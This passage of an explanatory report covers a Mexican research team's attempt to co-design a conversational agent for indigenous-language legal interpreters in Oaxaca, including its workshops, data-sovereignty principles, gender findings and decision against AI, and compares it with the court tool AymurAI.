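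Trejo's successors on the advisory council remained interested in AI. Their *Informe Anual de Actividades* for 2022–2023 includes a recommendation on how the institute they advised could apply UNESCO's principles for AI ethics. Mexico abolished the institute in 2025 and gave its regulatory work to a new commission.

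## What happened when Trejo's team tried to design AI with a gender perspective?

Most of Trejo's other remedies were for universities, governments and regulators to carry out. In the interpreters' project, she and her colleagues had to decide for themselves what to build, whom it should serve and who would own the data. They also wanted to work with a gender perspective, which means asking at each stage how a project's effects on people differ by gender.

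### From identifying languages to supporting interpreters

The project grew out of an online event on digital self-determination that Trejo helped organise in Mexico in late 2021. Two participants were Elena García, an interpreter who worked for CEPIADET, and the linguist Hamlet Antonio García Zúñiga. According to the extended Spanish version of Trejo and colleagues' paper, both stressed how hard it is for indigenous people to get justice in Mexico, and how much depends on interpreters. Trejo, Meza and García Zúñiga formed a team to explore whether AI could help.

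Their first idea was software that could identify a speaker's language. Mexican law recognises 364 variants of indigenous languages, but some officials assume there is only one language. A Maya defendant may therefore get an interpreter in any of 32 Mayan languages, and a mismatch can lead to a hasty conviction or a longer trial. García Zúñiga had experience working out which language a detainee spoke. Five to ten everyday words, such as "sun", "water" and "egg", can narrow a Mayan language down to the eastern or western division, then to a branch, and then to a group of languages. The software would have relied on a similarly short exchange.

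CEPIADET's members thought the tool would be useful, but they objected that it would help only if the authorities adopted it, and that identifying a language does not provide an interpreter. The team dropped the idea, partly because a tool that depended on the government would have given indigenous groups little control. Gaby León Ortiz of CEPIADET then joined the team, and the project's focus shifted to the interpreters' working conditions.

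Co-design took little effort here, since a conversation kept the team from building the wrong thing. But the researchers had settled on AI before they knew what problem it would solve. At the public dialogue in January 2023, Meza said that people should ask why they want a technology before asking how to build it, according to Derechos Digitales. Karla Prudencio described a stricter rule from her own work: "we only go to communities when they call us". In the interpreters' project, the researchers brought the technology, although somebody from CEPIADET had raised the problem.

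### How many interpreters are there?

About 7.4 million people in Mexico speak an indigenous language, and slightly more than half of them are women. In Oaxaca, the state where CEPIADET is based, about 91% of indigenous prisoners in 2012 had gone through their proceedings without an interpreter. By 2014 Mexico had 555 certified or accredited legal interpreters of indigenous languages. Only 189 of them (34%) were women, and women held 26 of the 92 certifications.

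In the English paper, the team writes that Mexico had 14 bilingual interpreters in 2007, and the Spanish version describes the rise to 555 as an almost fortyfold increase. This comparison is wrong because, in the government document the team quotes, 14 is the number of bilingual defenders (lawyers who represent the accused) in the Federal Public Defender's Office alone. The number of interpreters may well have grown a great deal, but these figures don't show by how much.

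The interpreters' working conditions were poor. If a hearing started two hours late and lasted ten minutes, the court paid for only ten minutes. Courts often found interpreters through acquaintances instead of through the official register, and rarely gave them time to study a case.

### The planned agent and the CARE principles

The team proposed a conversational agent that interpreters would use in Spanish. Interpreters could ask it about their next case, report late payment or discrimination, and help build shared resources. To make a glossary of legal terms, for example, the agent would collect entries from some interpreters, ask others to check them, and pass the results to the people running the system. Organisations such as CEPIADET would receive overall figures without names, which they could use to press for better policies. If the design proved feasible, the team would build a prototype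 and eventually hand the system over to interpreters' groups.

That last step was meant to protect data sovereignty, a community's authority over how data about it is collected, stored and used. A workshop participant gave an example that involved no software. A community held an assembly to count how many people wanted a COVID-19 vaccine, gave the figure to health workers, and got its vaccines before some neighbouring communities did.

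For more detailed rules, the team used the CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance wrote to give indigenous peoples more control over their data. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics.

| Principle | What it requires | What the team did |
|---|---|---|
| Collective benefit | Indigenous peoples benefit from the data | Planned to give interpreters' groups the agent and its data |
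| Authority to control | Indigenous peoples have a say over how others collect and use the data | Asked participants for signed consent and invited their comments on the Spanish paper |
| Responsibility | Researchers explain how the data will help and build people's skills | Taught workshops on AI and data, and made videos of interpreters describing their work in their own languages |
| Ethics | The project deals with unequal power and limits harm | Included León Ortiz in the team and tried to narrow the gap in knowledge between researchers and interpreters |

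The team also paid the interpreters for taking part, but it never finished the agreement meant to govern the collaboration. It sent the interpreters a draft with their invitations and planned a workshop to discuss it. The team then replaced that workshop with one on data sovereignty, reasoning that people needed to understand the subject before negotiating. It postponed the negotiation to the prototype stage, which the project never reached. The sponsor, the A+ Alliance, had already settled the licences and what the team would produce.

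The project therefore had each participant's consent, but only a draft of the kind of collective agreement Trejo recommended in the January 2023 dialogue.

### The workshops in Oaxaca

Nine interpreters recommended by CEPIADET attended three workshops in the city of Oaxaca on 7 and 8 October 2022. Between them they spoke six indigenous languages, including Mixtec, Zapotec and Mazatec, and they had one to eight years of experience. The team counted six women and three men, although four of the nine names on its participant list are usually men's names.

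The first workshop introduced conversational agents. UNAM's *Taller*, the session handout, includes exercises with two chatbots, a program that translates into Yucatec Maya and Otomi, and an image generator. Participants were to ask the generator for a man riding a horse on the moon, then a woman doing the same, and finally a female doctor with a patient. They also wrote scripts in which somebody offers an interpreter a job, and the subject of pay soon came up.

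They mostly wanted practical things from an agent: their work schedule, contract templates, help tracking payments, news of changes in the law, and directions to courts and prisons. They also wanted to share their experiences of hearings.

The next day's workshop on data sovereignty began with official statistics. Participants pointed out that the government publishes the percentage of indigenous prisoners who had an interpreter or a defender who knew their language, but not where those prisoners are, which communities they come from or which languages they speak. The team then asked how the agent could respect data sovereignty. This discussion stalled because participants were unsure what a conversational agent was and what they would have to do for it, so the researchers used the time to explain.

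### What the women and men said about gender

For the gender workshop, the team split the participants into women and men, each with facilitators of the same gender. Trejo had called binary classification a form of systemic violence in 2020. In the English paper, she and her colleagues acknowledge the limits of the binary split but say it suited the people who attended.

None of the women made a living from interpreting. They did it to help people from their communities and to keep their languages alive. Late or missing pay was the main obstacle to training, and the certification exams were in Mexico City, so candidates from Oaxaca had to pay for travel and accommodation. Most of the women attributed the discrimination they had suffered to being indigenous, not to being women. One reported gender discrimination. People had rejected her as an interpreter, saying they couldn't understand her,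 although she had communicated with the defendants without trouble at earlier meetings.

The women also described problems they did not call discrimination. Their families worried about the danger of the work, including the risk of femicide (the killing of women because they are women), and travel made it hard to look after children. An agent that asked only whether someone had suffered gender discrimination would probably miss much of this.

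The men were all single and had no children. According to the English paper, they generally felt that their gender did not affect their work, though they thought women got promotions and pay rises because they were women. In the Spanish version, which is much more critical, Trejo and colleagues write that the men answered questions about gender by talking about other things, tended to recognise a gender problem only where there was physical violence, and insisted that men were under more pressure. The men also admitted that people gossip when a woman leaves her village but say nothing when a man does.

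*Género y esferas del poder en la traducción e interpretación de lenguas* (Córdova-Hernández, López Curiel and Briseño Maas, 2024) suggests that the women in Oaxaca had good reason to see language and ethnicity as a large part of the problem. It cites a Zapotec woman whose father and brothers resisted her leaving to study because other families mocked them. López Curiel, herself a Mixtec interpreter, describes a judge who grew angry when her interpretation took longer than expected, and distrusted her because he couldn't follow it. The study uses a handful of selected accounts, so it cannot establish how common such experiences are.

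### Why the team decided against AI

The agent needed an organisation to run it and interpreters who would contribute regularly, and the team concluded that neither was available. No group of interpreters could take over the technology within the project's timetable, and the interpreters did not expect to help develop it or to produce shared knowledge. Organisations such as CEPIADET wanted statistics, but the interpreters, for whom interpreting was a side job, wanted help with their daily work. The team therefore judged the agent unsuitable "for the time being".

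The team explained the decision by saying that the agent could not guarantee the principles of co-design, digital autonomy and data sovereignty. It did not cite gender as a reason. The English paper lists gender perspective among the project's principles, where the extended Spanish version has "inclusion". Yet the Spanish version gives the fuller account of the gender workshop, including the woman's report of discrimination and the criticism of the men. The team had hoped to use the workshop's findings in the agent's design, for instance by collecting data on gender-based violence, but the project ended before it could.

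The agent's technical performance was not a reason either, since nobody had built it. The researchers might have been able to run a simple version themselves and give the interpreters some of the help they had asked for, but the interpreters would not have controlled it. The abstract of Trejo's 2023 talk, published by the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, describes AI as the wrong tool if the technology must follow the chosen principles at every stage, which is a narrower claim than the title, "When AI is not the solution".

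One could object that the researchers put their own principles ahead of the interpreters' practical needs. Trejo had criticised ideas of fairness that did not come from democracy and consensus, but people in Oaxaca did not vote on digital autonomy.

Control over the data also mattered for practical reasons. Courts often hire through acquaintances, so an interpreter could lose work if a complaint about a judge leaked. Removing names would not always protect the interpreter's identity. Mexico has only 20 speakers of Awakatek, so a complaint about a hearing in that language might be enough to identify the interpreter.

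The evidence that interpreters would not contribute is fairly weak. It comes from about seven hours of workshops with nine people who all worked with the same organisation. They had no prototype to try, and some still did not know what the agent was on the second day. People who cannot picture a system are unlikely to volunteer to maintain it, and they might have felt differently after using one. The lack of an organisation to run the agent is a stronger reason because it does not depend on how well the participants understood the proposal. However, the team does not specify how much money or how many staff CEPIADET would have needed.

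The team recommended simpler tools instead, such as an internet forum and a wiki for glossaries and maps of languages. These are cheaper and easier to run. But a wiki also needs people to write it, so if the interpreters really did not want to produce shared knowledge, it would have much the same problem as the agent.

The timetable may also have mattered. Estrada, Sanabria and colleagues explain in *Challenges and results of aiding in the construction of a Feminist AI* that the network funding the project allowed six months each for a paper, a prototype and a pilot. Six months is very little time to organise a profession. But the arrangement let a team publish a paper without building anything. Trejo and her colleagues point out that researchers usually report only the systems that get built, so their own account is useful, even though we cannot know from it whether the agent would have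 worked.

### AymurAI, a feminist tool that courts use

The same network supported AymurAI, a project that did produce a working tool. The tool, from the Argentine organisation DataGénero, collects data on gender-based violence from court rulings. The A+ Alliance's *Aymur AI* describes it as the network's first pilot. According to *AymurAI*, an entry in the research centre IRCAI's database of AI tools, the software combines a model that marks items such as names, places and dates in a text (named-entity recognition) with search patterns that find text in a predictable format, such as a case number (regular expressions).

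DataGénero originally planned to work with criminal courts in Argentina and Mexico, but by May 2025 the countries listed were Argentina and Costa Rica, according to KTH's *AymurAI project* (2025), the notice for a talk by DataGénero's Ivana Feldfeber. The tool has since won official approval in Buenos Aires. *Manual de uso AymurAI V2* (2026), published by the Consejo de la Magistratura de la Ciudad de Buenos Aires, the council that administers the city's courts, records that criminal court No. 10 proposed the software and that the approval followed a technical evaluation. Court staff can use it to remove personal details from rulings and to extract data semi-automatically. Approval is an achievement for a small feminist project, but it does not show how accurate the data is or whether anyone has used it to reduce violence.

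AymurAI had advantages that the interpreters' project lacked. Court No. 10 had been publishing its decisions as a dataset since 2015, and feminist organisations were already using them, as Marabotto reports in *El prestigio se recupera con apertura*. The court also had staff to process the documents. The interpreters' agent would have had to persuade busy people to create the data first. *Reimagining Data Work* (2026) describes a similar case in which two earlier AI tools, developed with activists, help them filter news reports and record cases of feminicide.

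Like the language-identification tool, AymurAI depends on the authorities, which was CEPIADET's first objection to that tool. Court officials operate AymurAI, and the women whose cases appear in the rulings do not control the data. Trejo's team might also have built something if it had accepted that arrangement. The arrangement makes sense for court rulings, since the courts already hold the documents, but it would have been much worse for interpreters' complaints about the courts.

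### Would today's language models change the decision?

The Oaxaca workshops took place almost two months before ChatGPT came out. The chatbots in the handout were Alizia and Cleverbot, which gave the interpreters little idea of what conversational agents could soon do. A workshop today would probably need less time to explain the basic idea.

Large language models also weaken one of the team's reasons, which was that the agent would have depended for much of its content on interpreters who did not expect to provide it. A current model can draft a contract or explain a legal term in Spanish without their help. It could meet several of the needs the interpreters listed, though it may not know which bus goes to a particular prison, and interpreters would still have to write or check a legal glossary in Mixtec.

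It would not solve the problem of control. If interpreters reported their difficulties to a company's chatbot, the company would receive the data. A group could download a model and run it on its own computer, but somebody would have to pay for the machine, keep it secure and decide who could see the reports. The team could not find an organisation ready to do that in 2022, and having a better model would not make one easier to find. CEPIADET's objections to the original idea also still apply. Even if software could recognise every variant of Mixtec, a court would have to use it, find an interpreter and pay for one.
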